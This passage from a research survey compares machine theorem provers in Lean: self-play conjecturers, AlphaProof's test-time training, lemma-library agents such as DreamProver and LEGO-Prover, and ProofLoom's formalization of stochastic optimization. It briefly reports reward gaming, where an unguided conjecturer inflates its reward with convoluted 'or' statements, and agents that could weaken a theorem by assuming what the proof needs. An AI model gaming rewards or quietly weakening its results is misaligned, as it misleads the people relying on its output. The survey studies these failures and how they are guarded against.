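| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 28.2% | 33.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 22.9% | 26.4% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 22.5% | 25.7% | 24.8% |

On LeanPhysBench, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that, with PhysLib in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 34.5% of the problems and the specialized provers only 12.5% to 14.5%. Models had 16 attempts in both studies. The results differ mostly for the specialized provers. Provers from the same three families scored roughly 2 to 2.4 times as high on PhysLean, while Claude's scores were almost identical in the two studies.

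The amount of context is probably part of the reason. Each PhysLean problem comes with a short, mostly relevant header, while LeanPhysBench puts a whole library in the prompt. The results by subject fit this explanation. Contexts in quantum field theory are about a third longer than in the other areas, and it is the only area where Claude beat DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Zhang and colleagues also used a prompt that suited the specialized provers. It placed the header and statement at the start of the answer, so the model only had to continue with the proof. They asked GPT-5 and Claude to write a proof plan first.

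The mathematics also differs. Many PhysLean lemmas state basic algebraic properties, such as linearity or behavior at zero, and resemble Mathlib lemmas more than LeanPhysBench's statements about physical units do. Finally, no general-purpose model appears in both studies, so the PhysLean results don't include Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest on LeanPhysBench.

Neither study varied these factors separately. Still, small specialized provers seem able to use local definitions when the context is short and the algebra is familiar, so the LeanPhysBench results shouldn't be taken to mean that they can't. PhysProver's lead over Claude shouldn't be given much weight either, since it is five lemmas in a test where no model could see Lean's error messages.

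### Self-play in STP

PhysProver's conjecturer never changes. In the method that inspired PhysProver, *STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover; Dong and Ma, 2025), the conjecturer trains alongside the prover, which is called self-play. Dong and Ma wanted a prover to keep improving even when it fails on nearly every remaining problem and so receives almost no training signal. At one stage of their experiments, a prover made 2.5 million attempts at 79,000 statements it had not yet proved, and 131 of the attempts succeeded, but it could prove at least 47% of the statements its conjecturer wrote.

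One language model is both conjecturer and prover. As conjecturer, it takes a proved theorem and a lemma from the theorem's proof and writes a related statement. As prover, it makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each unsolved problem from an existing collection. The prover is then trained on the correct proofs, except those of statements it already proves at least half the time.

Training the conjecturer is more delicate, because a conjecturer that learns only to write provable statements will write trivial ones. Dong and Ma train it on conjectures that meet several conditions:

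- The prover succeeds in at least one attempt but in no more than a quarter of them.
- The successful proof uses the lemma the conjecturer started from.
- The statement is not too long for its proof. The program ranks conjectures by proof length divided by statement length and drops the lowest 20%.

The program then reweights the remaining conjectures to resemble the unsolved problems in the collection, so that the conjecturer doesn't settle on one topic.

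One seed was the inequality 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. The conjecturer generalized it to 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every positive integer n. The new statement is harder, but it can be proved the same way, by expanding the power and dropping non-negative terms.

After 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, the system had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements translated into Lean by machine. The previous best was 13.2%, from a method without a conjecturer. Many LeanWorkbook statements can't be proved as written, for instance because the original problem left out an assumption. Dong and Ma estimate that a perfect prover could prove only 39% to 69% of the collection. Adding the conjectures to the final training data also raised scores on two other benchmarks by 2 to 3 points. All of these tests use competition or textbook mathematics.

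### LeanConjecturer and the topology experiment

*LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) kept the conjecturer fixed and concentrated on screening its statements. OpenAI's o3 read a Mathlib file and wrote variations on its theorems, and an ordinary program added the imports and context. Lean then checked that each statement was well formed, that a search for existing results did not prove it immediately, and that the automatic tactic `aesop` could not prove it. The new statements became seeds for another round, up to 15 times.

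o3 wrote 12,289 conjectures from 40 Mathlib files. Of these, 10,950 (89%) were well formed, 4,130 were also new, and 3,776 passed all three checks. In PhysProver, 24% of conjectures were well formed. The two studies used different conjecturers and prompts, but the contrast suggests that conjecturers, like provers, do worse outside Mathlib.

None of the three checks shows that a conjecture is true or worth proving. For example, one of the team's published theorems assumes that two sets are pre-open (a notion from topology), but its conclusion holds for any two sets. Training on such problems gives a prover practice with the surrounding library but teaches it nothing about the new notion.

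The team then trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on 192 conjectures about the interior and closure of sets, both of which Mathlib covers. They included true and false conjectures alike. After ten passes over these problems, they added 121 conjectures about semi-open sets, a notion they defined themselves, and continued for 24 more passes. With 128 attempts per problem, the results on the original 192 were:

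| | Before training | After ten passes | After all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts out of 24,576 | 2,285 | 3,657 | 5,307 |
| Problems solved at least once | 47 | 49 | 50 |

The number of successful attempts more than doubled, but the model solved only three new problems. Training mainly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve, which were the same problems it had trained on.

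The team also tested the model on new material, using 14 conjectures about alpha-open sets and related notions. A set is alpha-open if it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior. The model solved 9 of the 14 both before and after training, while the share of attempts that succeeded rose from 26% to 30%. This is the closest the study comes to a new domain, but the new definition unfolds in one step into notions the model had just practiced. It is discouraging that training did not increase the number of problems solved even here, although 14 problems are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

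A team can also use machine-written problems without training on them. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a loop in which a model writes conjectures, proves them and learns proof strategies from its context. The model rediscovered a research-level theorem this way.

### Self-play with a guide

Self-play has a problem that shows up only in long runs. If the conjecturer's reward depends on how often the prover succeeds, it can earn that reward by writing statements that are hard only because they are convoluted. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, added a third role, the Guide, to prevent this. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The conjecturer reads an unsolved target problem and writes a simpler related one, the prover makes eight attempts at it, and the Guide grades it. The conjecturer's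 reward is

R = R_solve × R_guide

If s is the share of attempts that succeed, R_solve is 1 − s. It is 0 if no attempt succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. The Guide rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the statement has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. Then

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

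with a minimum of 0, and an automatic 0 if complexity is 3 or 4. Suppose the prover solves a conjecture in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy. Its reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. An equally hard conjecture whose conclusion strings together unrelated alternatives gets 0.

Bailey and colleagues ran the system on 3,323 problems, mostly competition-style, that other researchers had machine-translated into Lean. Without the Guide, the share of conjectures with an "or" in the conclusion rose from under 10% to more than 80%, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The prover solved more of these conjectures than with the Guide, but fewer of the target problems. Bailey and colleagues estimate from the shape of the learning curves that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without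 it. This 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty they report for such estimates.

Showing the conjecturer the unsolved problems mattered more. Without either these problems or the Guide, the system did no better than ordinary training with checker rewards. With both, the system eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary training had never solved, though it also made about twice as many attempts. It overtook STP after about a million attempts.

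The training algorithm can also undermine self-play. When the team used an algorithm that compares attempts within a group, the prover became almost deterministic and solved most problems either every time or never, so the conjecturer received almost no reward. A simpler algorithm that reinforced correct proofs of hard problems avoided this.

Bailey and colleagues emphasize that their 7B model eventually solved more of the targets than the 671B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But the large model had four attempts per problem, while the small one trained on the targets for 200 rounds and made about 1,600 attempts at each. The result shows that long training on a fixed set of problems can help a model solve more of them, but it doesn't show that the small model is the better prover.

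Of these four projects, only PhysProver tested its model on a library outside mathematics. Onda and colleagues introduced a few local definitions in topology, while Dong and Ma, and Bailey and colleagues, used only competition and textbook problems. The best-developed forms of self-play therefore have no results from a domain with little formalization.

### A theory of when self-play keeps growing

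*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) studies mathematically when a prover and a conjecturer can keep extending what they can prove. It treats theorems as points in an infinite graph. An edge can connect two theorems only if every prover of the kind under study is about as likely to prove one as the other. The conjecturer moves from a theorem to a random neighbor.

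Their result depends on five assumptions:

- The system starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs it knows.
- Whenever it trains on theorems with known proofs, the new prover succeeds with probability at least p on all but a small share ε of theorems of that kind.
- Success rates on neighboring theorems differ by at most p/2.
- The conjecturer can list the neighbors of any theorem.
- The graph is well connected. For some constant κ, at least 1/κ of the edge ends in any finite set of theorems belong to edges that lead out of the set. (This is the version for a conjecturer that picks all neighbors with equal probability.)

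The loop then works as follows. If the prover succeeds on a theorem with probability at least p, it succeeds on each neighbor with probability at least p/2. It can therefore find a proof of the neighbor by trying repeatedly, and that proof becomes training data for the next prover. Because many edges lead out of any finite set, the training problems spread over more and more theorems. Chen and Li prove that, with high probability, the number of theorems the system can prove after t rounds is at least

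C × [(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]²ᵗ

where C does not depend on t. The guarantee grows exponentially if ε is less than 1/(2κ²). With κ = 2, the limit on ε is 0.125. At ε = 0.05, the lower bound grows by about 18% per round. At ε = 0.15 it shrinks, and the theorem no longer promises any progress.

The assumption about training is very strong. It means that a prover of fixed size can learn each new set of theorems from the same number of examples, however many sets it has already learned. Real models forget old skills and run out of capacity.

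For new domains, the assumptions about neighbors matter most, and TaoBench's backwards induction exercise shows how they can fail. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in half its attempts but proved Tao's mathematically equivalent version in none of 128. If p is 0.5, neighbors' success rates may differ by at most 25 percentage points, so these two versions could not be neighbors. A change of definitions can therefore keep equivalent theorems from being neighbors.

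Chen and Li note that a real graph may consist of dense clusters with few links between them. A random conjecturer then stays in one cluster most of the time, producing more theorems of a kind the prover can already prove. They propose a conjecturer that prefers neighbors leading to different parts of the graph. In an idealized case with clusters of 100 theorems, where each theorem has links to four other clusters, a random step leaves the cluster about 4% of the time, compared with roughly 80% under their method. But the method can only follow existing links, and their theory can't establish whether decision theory has enough links to the mathematics that current provers can handle.

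### What the method can and cannot supply

A small library can yield many problems, but someone has to write the definitions first. Onda and colleagues generated 412 conjectures from a Mathlib file that contained a single theorem, and 108 of them were well formed and could not be proved by `aesop`. They told their conjecturer to write only theorem statements, and PhysProver's conjecturer took every definition from PhysLean. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* describes an agent that needs no seed theorems and has found tens of thousands of results by itself, but it still starts from given axioms and rules of inference.

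The problems also stay close to their seeds. Zhang and colleagues observe that PhysProver's conjectures were mostly special cases, restatements that spell out a definition, and algebraic variants. In decision theory, a seed might be the theorem that the expected utility of a mixture of two lotteries is the weighted average of their expected utilities. Conjectures generated from it would set one weight to zero, write the expectation as a sum, or mix three lotteries. These are good exercises and useful supporting lemmas, but they would not prepare a prover to construct a utility function from axioms about preferences, which requires a different kind of argument.

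Discarding unproved conjectures narrows the range further. Suppose a conjecturer writes equal numbers of two kinds of true statement, and a prover succeeds in 20% of its attempts on one kind and 1% on the other. If it makes 16 attempts at each statement, it proves about 97% of the easier kind and 15% of the harder kind, so about 87% of the training set consists of problems it was already fairly good at. This is hard to avoid, because a problem on which the prover always fails gives it no training signal. A stronger agent could prove more of the conjectures, confirming that they are true. But the small prover would still get no reward on them at first, and its results after imitation suggest that copying the agent's proofs could make it worse. Self-play would work better, since the conjecturer can write harder problems as the prover improves, but PhysProver used a single fixed set of problems.

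Provability is also a bad test of whether a statement is meaningful. If no preference satisfies a field's definition of rational preference, as in the earlier example, the check will keep vacuous theorems about rational preferences. Dong and Ma's requirement that the proof use the seed lemma would catch some of these cases, because a proof from a contradiction usually doesn't need the lemma. The Guide's rubric has no item for contradictory premises. When Bailey and colleagues had GPT-5 mini remove impossible problems from their targets, they told it to count problems with contradictory premises as solvable. That does little damage in competition mathematics, where the definitions are well established, but in a new field a person would need to check the definitions before thousands of problems are generated from them.

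## Learning inside the new domain while proving

PhysProver finished training before it was given any test lemmas, but a system can also learn after it receives the theorem it has to prove. It can update its own weights (test-time training), or it can save the lemmas and proofs it writes and consult them later. In principle, the system can make its practice material from the problem itself, so nobody has to write exercises for the field first.

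### Training on variants of one problem

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how AlphaProof does this. AlphaProof has a network of 3 billion parameters that reads the current Lean goal, proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search then explores the proposals. The team first trained the network on about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had translated from about one million problems in English. If AlphaProof still can't prove a theorem, it starts a second round of training on that theorem alone:

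1. Gemini writes variants of the theorem, such as special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous statements. A program adds more by making small changes to the hypotheses and the conclusion.
2. Lean rejects the badly formed variants. The most promising of the rest become seeds for new ones, for up to 15 rounds, which yields hundreds of thousands of variants.
3. A copy of AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the theorem and its variants, and trains on its successes.
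4. The training stops when AlphaProof proves the original theorem.

A prover learns nothing from a theorem it always fails to prove, but some of the variants are easy enough to prove, and training on them may help it prove the original. False variants are useful too, because AlphaProof also trains on disproofs. PhysProver's team had to discard false statements.

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 189 from the Putnam competition. They measured computation in time on TPUs, Google's AI chips:

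| Method | Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants added about 15 points on the IMO problems and 17 on the Putnam problems compared with a 12-hour search, but it used 1,000 times as much computation. The table has no search-only result at that scale. For each tenfold increase in computation, search gained 4.1 to 4.5 points between 2 minutes and 12 hours, and training on variants gained 4.9 to 5.6. If search had kept improving at the same rate, training would have added only two or three points more than search. But search may well have leveled off, in which case training accounts for more of the gain.

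The final scores also varied a lot by subject. AlphaProof solved 76% of the IMO problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. IMO combinatorics problems often define their own game or process, so they are probably the closest these tests come to problems with local definitions, though they are also hard for other reasons.

Hubert and colleagues write that competition problems stay within "a known fixed library of mathematical concepts", while research requires people to keep adding concepts to the library. They leave open whether training on variants would work in research. Even with so much computation, their own system needed people to fill gaps in the library. Mathlib lacked so much of Olympiad geometry, including incircles, that many problems were impractical even to state, and the team used a separate system for geometry. For the other subjects, they added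 a few definitions, about 100 elementary theorems and some tactics by hand.

The computation required is another obstacle for a small field. Each of the three problems that AlphaProof solved at the 2024 IMO took two to three days of this training. AlphaProof can train on several theorems at once, so a project in decision theory could spread the computation over its unproved theorems, but the published results cover only competition problems.

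### Aristotle and definitions with few lemmas

Aristotle, the Harmonic system that did about as well as Gemini on software verification, uses a simpler kind of test-time training. In *Aristotle*, the Harmonic Team (2025) describes how a language model drafts an informal proof and breaks it into lemmas, and Aristotle then searches for Lean proofs of the lemmas and the main theorem. If the main theorem remains unproved, the team retrains Aristotle's model on records of these searches and tries again. The lemmas give the model easier problems to learn from, much as variants do in AlphaProof.

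The Harmonic Team adds that test-time training helps with new Lean abstractions that have only basic supporting lemmas. Proofs about these abstractions require long chains of elementary steps, which the model can produce more easily after training on its early attempts at them, almost as if the library had more lemmas.

Suppose a decision theory file uses a ≽ b to mean "a is at least as good as b", assumes that ≽ is transitive, and defines a ≻ b to mean that a ≽ b holds and b ≽ a does not. Many proofs will need the fact that a ≻ b and b ≽ c together imply a ≻ c. If the file has no lemma for this, the prover has to derive it each time. Transitivity gives a ≽ c. If c ≽ a were also true, then b ≽ c and c ≽ a would give b ≽ a, which contradicts a ≻ b. A model trained on a few proofs containing this argument should be able to reproduce it quickly.

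The team gives no figures, examples or comparison to support its remark about new abstractions. It also says that test-time training let Aristotle solve hard problems that the base model could not solve with the same search budget, but gives no numbers.

The most relevant result in *Aristotle* concerns Tao's *Analysis I*, the source of the TaoBench exercises. Aristotle worked through a few chapters, found counterexamples to four exercises that were false as written, and proved all the others it received. The best model in TaoBench solved only about half of Tao's versions. The Harmonic Team doesn't give the number of exercises or the amount of computation, or say whether Aristotle retrained on the exercises. Aristotle can also start from a file of proved lemmas, which TaoBench's prompts mostly left out. The result is good evidence that a specialized system can handle definitions unlike Mathlib's,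 but little evidence that test-time training helps.

Aristotle also introduces new definitions. In its proof of a 2025 IMO problem about functions f on the positive integers, it defined the set of primes p with f(p) > 1 and used this set in several lemmas. Unlike the basic definitions of a new field, a definition like this appears only in the proof, so a bad one can't change what the theorem means.

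### Learning proof strategies from earlier proofs

Test-time training requires retraining the model, which most users of general-purpose models can't do. They can instead put the model's earlier proofs in its prompt. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* tests this with OpenAI's o3 on three notions from topology that Mathlib lacks, including alpha-open sets. The researchers called the notions P1, P2 and P3 so that o3 couldn't recall facts about them by name.

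Each run began with a file containing only the three definitions. The model, o3, wrote conjectures and tried to prove each one up to 16 times, guided by Lean's error messages. Successful proofs went into the file, which o3 read before continuing. It proved an average of 106 theorems per run.

The researchers wanted to see whether o3 would discover that the intersection of two alpha-open sets is alpha-open. Recall that a set A is alpha-open if it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior. Call that larger set U, and let W be the corresponding set for B. Every point of A ∩ B lies in the open set U ∩ W, so it is enough to show that any open set V around a point y of U ∩ W contains a point in the interiors of both A and B:

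- Since y is in the closure of A's interior, the open set V ∩ W around y contains some point a of A's interior.
- Since a is in W, it is in the closure of B's interior. The part of V inside A's interior is an open set around a, so it contains a point of B's interior.

That last point is in V and in both interiors. The proof is short but has to use the two conditions one after the other. o3 found it in 5 of 20 runs. A simpler procedure, in which o3 wrote each statement together with its proof, produced 328 theorems per run but never this one.

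The researchers then tested whether the file had helped. For each of the five successful runs, they had o3 try the theorem again 16 times, giving it the theorems it had generated earlier in that run, 49 on average. It succeeded in 7 of 80 attempts, compared with none of 80 when given only the definitions. The proof they published cites none of the generated theorems and relies only on general facts about open sets. They conclude that o3 learned strategies for such proofs from the file rather than using it as a source of lemmas.

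This fits the *miniCTX* result that GPT-4o did better when it could read earlier proofs as well as the lemma statements. Another possible explanation is that a file full of true theorems about the same notions made o3 less likely to give up. The prompt told o3 to return nothing if it decided the theorem was false, and when the researchers asked for a proof in ordinary English, o3 called the theorem false all 16 times. The researchers don't report how many of the 80 failures were refusals. They also used only files from runs that had already succeeded, so an average file would probably help less.

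In a larger test, o3 tried to prove all 2,123 generated theorems again. It proved 2,106 with the earlier theorems in its prompt and 1,935 (91%) with only the definitions. Here o3 could cite the earlier theorems as lemmas, so the gain may not come only from learning proof strategies. The comparison also favors the longer prompt, because o3 had already proved every theorem with the earlier ones in its prompt. The researchers kept using o3 partly because GPT-5 was too good at these problems from the start, so current models may need harder theorems before this kind of learning makes a difference.

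### DreamProver's wake and sleep stages

A file that keeps growing eventually becomes too long to be useful. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from PhysProver, describes an agent that condenses its experience into a small library of lemmas. The agent goes through a set of training theorems five times, each time with a wake stage and a sleep stage.

In the wake stage, the agent tries to prove each training theorem using its library, which is empty at first. If it fails, it writes a proof outline with gaps, turns each gap into a smaller theorem, and tries to prove those. It can break these down again, up to three levels deep.

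In the sleep stage, a language model writes a description of each theorem that the agent proved or used as a step. A program groups theorems with similar descriptions, and the model proposes more general lemmas for each group. The agent keeps a lemma only if it resembles a theorem in the group, doesn't duplicate an existing lemma, and has a proof that Lean accepts. The library stays below 100 lemmas, so all of it fits in a prompt. When it is full, the agent drops the lemmas it has used least.

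The agent then attempts new theorems. It first tries a direct proof with the library in its prompt. If that fails, it writes an outline and fills the gaps separately.

Zhang and colleagues tested DreamProver in two fields that Mathlib covers poorly. FormalML-Hard contains 122 theorems from machine learning theory, drawn from two Lean libraries. The geometry column below combines 10 high school competition problems and 19 Olympiad problems. (The paper prints some wrong percentages for the high school problems, so counts are safer.)

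| Model | FormalML-Hard, model alone | FormalML-Hard, DreamProver | Geometry, model alone | Geometry, DreamProver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 59 of 122 | 95 of 122 | 1 of 29 | 14 of 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 of 122 | 85 of 122 | 0 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 of 122 | 93 of 122 | 3 of 29 | 16 of 29 |

These are large gains, and the weaker models nearly caught up with the strongest. But the library was only one of DreamProver's advantages. It could also repair a proof up to six times using Lean's error messages and break a theorem into parts. The models alone made 32 separate attempts, with relevant axioms and theorems in the prompt. On FormalML-Hard, DreamProver also wrote between 1.2 and 2.3 times as many tokens per theorem, not counting those used to learn the library.

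DreamProver also learned from other theorems in the same field. For machine learning theory, it trained on the FormalML theorems with medium-length human proofs and was tested on those with the longest. Both sets come from the same two Lean libraries. One of the learned lemmas is a recursion from the analysis of Nesterov's method, an optimization algorithm, and a lemma that specific is most useful for other steps of the same analysis. The test therefore resembles work in a half-formalized field more than work in a new one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, where training theorems are scarce, the agent could build its library while working on the target theorems, but they leave this for future work.

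They did not include specialized provers in these two tests. They say such provers have no training in these fields and do much worse even with extra context, but they give no scores, so the claim adds little evidence about transfer.

### How much the library contributed

The only test that isolates DreamProver's library uses 154 competition inequalities, a subject that models already know well:

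| Version of DreamProver | Inequalities solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| One pass instead of repeated cycles | 76 |
| One pass, without grouping similar theorems | 53 |
| No library | 55 |
| Lemmas retrieved from a large library, as in LEGO-Prover | 61 |

The full library nearly doubled the number of problems solved, while the version without grouping did no better than no library. GPT-5.3-Codex alone had solved 56 of the same problems in 32 attempts, so breaking up theorems and repairing proofs did not seem to help without good lemmas. These results make it more likely that the library also mattered in machine learning theory.

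Still, DreamProver without its library may be a weak baseline. Hilbert, another agent that breaks theorems into parts, solved 89 of these inequalities using the same GPT-5.3-Codex and a specialized prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, but no library that carries over between problems. DreamProver solved 15 more than Hilbert, compared with 49 more than its own version without a library. Many of the lemmas it learned are famous results, such as Schur's inequality, which the model already knew and only had to prove in Lean. In a new field, the agent would more often have to work out which lemmas would be useful.

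### The dispute over LEGO-Prover

LEGO-Prover, an earlier system, shows why a test without the library is necessary. It translates informal proofs into Isabelle, another proof assistant. One part of the system works on problems while another writes lemmas and generalizes them for a shared library. Its creators credited this library with much of the system's success on miniF2F.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, checked whether the proofs used this library. They ran LEGO-Prover three times with GPT-4o mini and examined the 189 successful proofs. Thirteen contained a library lemma word for word, but no lemma appeared that way in more than one proof. One lemma's name appeared in two proofs, but in a faulty step that an automatic correction then replaced. They also looked for lemmas that the model had copied with changes, and again found none used in more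 than one proof.

The lemmas were mostly too specific. One states that the product of 2^(2^k) + 3^(2^k) over all k < n equals 3^(2^n) − 2^(2^n), which is very useful for one problem but probably not for any others. An earlier study, *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), found only one case of reuse in the logs that LEGO-Prover's creators published. When the researchers stopped the system from sharing lemmas between problems, it performed similarly.

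The apparent benefit of the library came mostly from extra computation. LEGO-Prover's creators had compared it with a simpler method at the same number of attempts, but each LEGO-Prover attempt costs at least five times as much. Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, repeated the comparison at roughly equal cost:

| Model | Problems | Simple method | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
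|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 24 | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 | 20.8% | 30.6% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 244 | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 244 | 8.2% | 29.0% | 15.7% |

With equal compute, LEGO-Prover was clearly better only with Llama 3.1. Even with that model, its 212 successful proofs reused at most a handful of lemmas, so the library probably doesn't explain the improvement.

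DreamProver, whose paper shares an author, Xujie Si, with the critiques of LEGO-Prover, does better on lemma reuse. On the inequalities, 71 of its 104 proofs used at least one learned lemma. However, *DreamProver* counts any use on a test theorem as reuse, while Berlot-Attwell and colleagues require a lemma to appear in at least two proofs. The inequality proofs used 35 lemmas a total of 93 times, so many lemmas would pass the stricter test. In combinatorics, DreamProver used 19 lemmas only 23 times, so most of them appeared once. Even a single use is some evidence of transfer, because DreamProver had learned the lemma from other problems. *DreamProver* reports no such counts for machine learning theory, and no run there with an empty library and the same budget.

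How much a lemma library helps probably depends on the subject too. LEGO-Prover's test problems come from many different competitions and have little in common, so even a good library might not have helped much. Theorems in a single theory share far more, and GenLimitLib made a large difference to some new theorems in its field. Decision theory should be closer to that case, because its theorems reuse the same facts about preferences, acts and utilities. LEGO-Prover's failure is therefore weak evidence against building lemmas in such a field.

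## Large agent projects that build formal theories as they go

DreamProver and LEGO-Prover wrote their own lemmas, but about concepts that people had already defined. In 2026, several teams took on subjects where much of the theory was missing as well. Their agents use newer models than most of the controlled tests did, so the results give a better idea of what is now possible. But few of these projects included a comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the missing theory hindered them.

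### A small library for combinatorics on words

*LAMP* (Srinivasan and Patawar, 2026) does compare systems, in combinatorics on words, the study of patterns in sequences of symbols, which Mathlib doesn't cover. Srinivasan and Patawar first wrote a Lean library of 22 definitions and 71 lemmas. A border of a word, for example, is a shorter word that appears at both its beginning and its end, so "ab" is a border of "abcab". A number p is a period if symbols p places apart always agree, so "abcab" has period 3. One of the test theorems is that a word of length n has a border of length b exactly when it has period n − b.

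LAMP is an agent with a planner, which picks a strategy and names the lemmas to use, and a builder, which writes the Lean proof. Both read the relevant library files, and the builder can also look up definitions and lemmas. The agent may try three plans and build each one up to three times, using Lean's error messages. Srinivasan and Patawar ran it on Kimi K2.6, a general-purpose model, and tested it on 90 theorems:

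| System | Theorems solved out of 90 |
|---|---|
| LAMP | 87 |
| LAMP without a separate planner | 77 |
| LAMP without lookup tools | 76 |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 53 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 8 |
| Kimina-Prover-7B | 3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 1 |

One of LAMP's three failures was on the false theorem that if a word is not a repetition of a shorter word, its smallest period is its full length. The word "aba" is a counterexample because it has period 2. The planner identified the mistake, so it did not write a proof.

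These scores count LAMP's nine attempts as one, so the fairest comparison is between the specialized provers and Kimi K2.6 on its own. All received the same information about the library, but Kimi solved 53 theorems while the best specialized prover solved 8. Srinivasan and Patawar attribute this gap to specialized provers having no mechanism for using such information. That claim is too strong, because DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did well with the local definitions and lemmas in PhysLean, though it had 16 attempts there.

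The setup may also have put the provers at a disadvantage. As a check, Srinivasan and Patawar ran Goedel-Prover-V2 on ten competition problems, the kind it was trained on. The 32B version solved two and the 8B version solved six. Two out of ten is very poor for this prover, and the larger version should not do worse than the smaller one. The score of 1 out of 90 therefore probably understates the provers' ability. Kimi K2.6 is also a much larger and newer model than any of the three provers.

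Srinivasan and Patawar conclude that access to a field's definitions and lemmas is the decisive factor in a new domain. Their experiment can't show this, because every system in it had that access. The definitions are also fairly shallow. A word is just a Lean list, and Mathlib has many lemmas about lists, so unfolding a definition gives the prover familiar material to work with, as in TaoBench's squeeze theorem.

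### ProofLoom

*ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes a system that writes its own library, whereas people wrote LAMP's before the agent started. The system receives a published algorithm, a theorem about it and the published proof, and produces Lean versions of all three. The field is stochastic optimization, which studies algorithms that minimize a function using noisy information about it. Mathlib contains the underlying probability and convex analysis but very little that connects them to these algorithms.

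ProofLoom starts from the target theorem and adds definitions and lemmas as the proof requires them. If it built the supporting theory first, a bad definition might go unnoticed until a proof depended on it, after a lot of other work had been built on that definition.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an algorithm called stochastic mirror descent. At step t, the algorithm is at a point xₜ, draws a random sample ξₜ, and computes G(xₜ, ξₜ), a noisy estimate of the gradient g(xₜ). The textbook assumes that the estimate is correct on average at every fixed point x:

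E[G(x, ξ)] = g(x)

The proof needs the same fact at xₜ, which is itself random because it depends on the earlier samples:

E[G(xₜ, ξₜ) | ξ₁, …, ξₜ₋₁] = g(xₜ)

A textbook goes from one equation to the other without explanation. In Lean, the agent has to prove a lemma that connects the two, using the facts that the earlier samples determine xₜ and that the algorithm draws ξₜ independently of those samples. If the agent's definition of the algorithm leaves these facts out, it can't prove the lemma and has to change the definition.

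The system works as follows:

1. It writes a first version of the definitions, assumptions and target theorem.
2. A planner breaks the published proof into intermediate claims, and a prover tries to prove them. An auditor compares the Lean proof with the published argument and looks for missing links and unnecessary detours.
3. If a definition blocks the proof, one agent proposes a revision and another, the Judge, accepts or rejects it.
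4. When the proof is complete, the system generalizes the reusable definitions and lemmas and adds them to a library called SOptLib, along with notes on modeling decisions and failed approaches.

Revising definitions is risky, because the easiest repair is often to assume whatever the proof needs. In the example, an agent could simply add the second equation as a hypothesis. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would be weaker than the published one. ProofLoom therefore requires a written contract for each revision. Let D be the claims that the revision relies on and the published proof derives, P the claims proved so far, O the claims listed as still to be proved, and A any new assumptions. The revision must satisfy

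D ⊆ P ∪ O and D ∩ A = ∅

The system must prove every derived claim or keep it on the list, and it may not assume any of them. The Judge, a language model, enforces this by checking the source text. When Wang and colleagues removed the Judge in a test on 43 recorded obstacles, incorrect repairs rose from one to six and correct ones fell from 33 to 29.

They also compared ProofLoom with six other agent setups on ten algorithms from a textbook and five from research papers. Each system had up to 48 hours per task. Experts rated the results from 1 to 7 for completeness and faithfulness to the source, without knowing which system had produced them:

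| System | Textbook algorithms | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| ProofLoom | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Archon | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Trellis | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| LeanMarathon | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| OpenGauss | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Codex with its goals feature | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Codex alone | 2.8 | 2.8 |

*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that its agent formalized all seven target theorems from two papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős, while Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

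Codex's rating was low, but Lwin found that it could prove at least 93 of 100 software verification theorems in tasks where people had already written the definitions and theorem statements. Ratings and success rates aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that writing a faithful theory is now harder for agents than proving theorems in an existing one.

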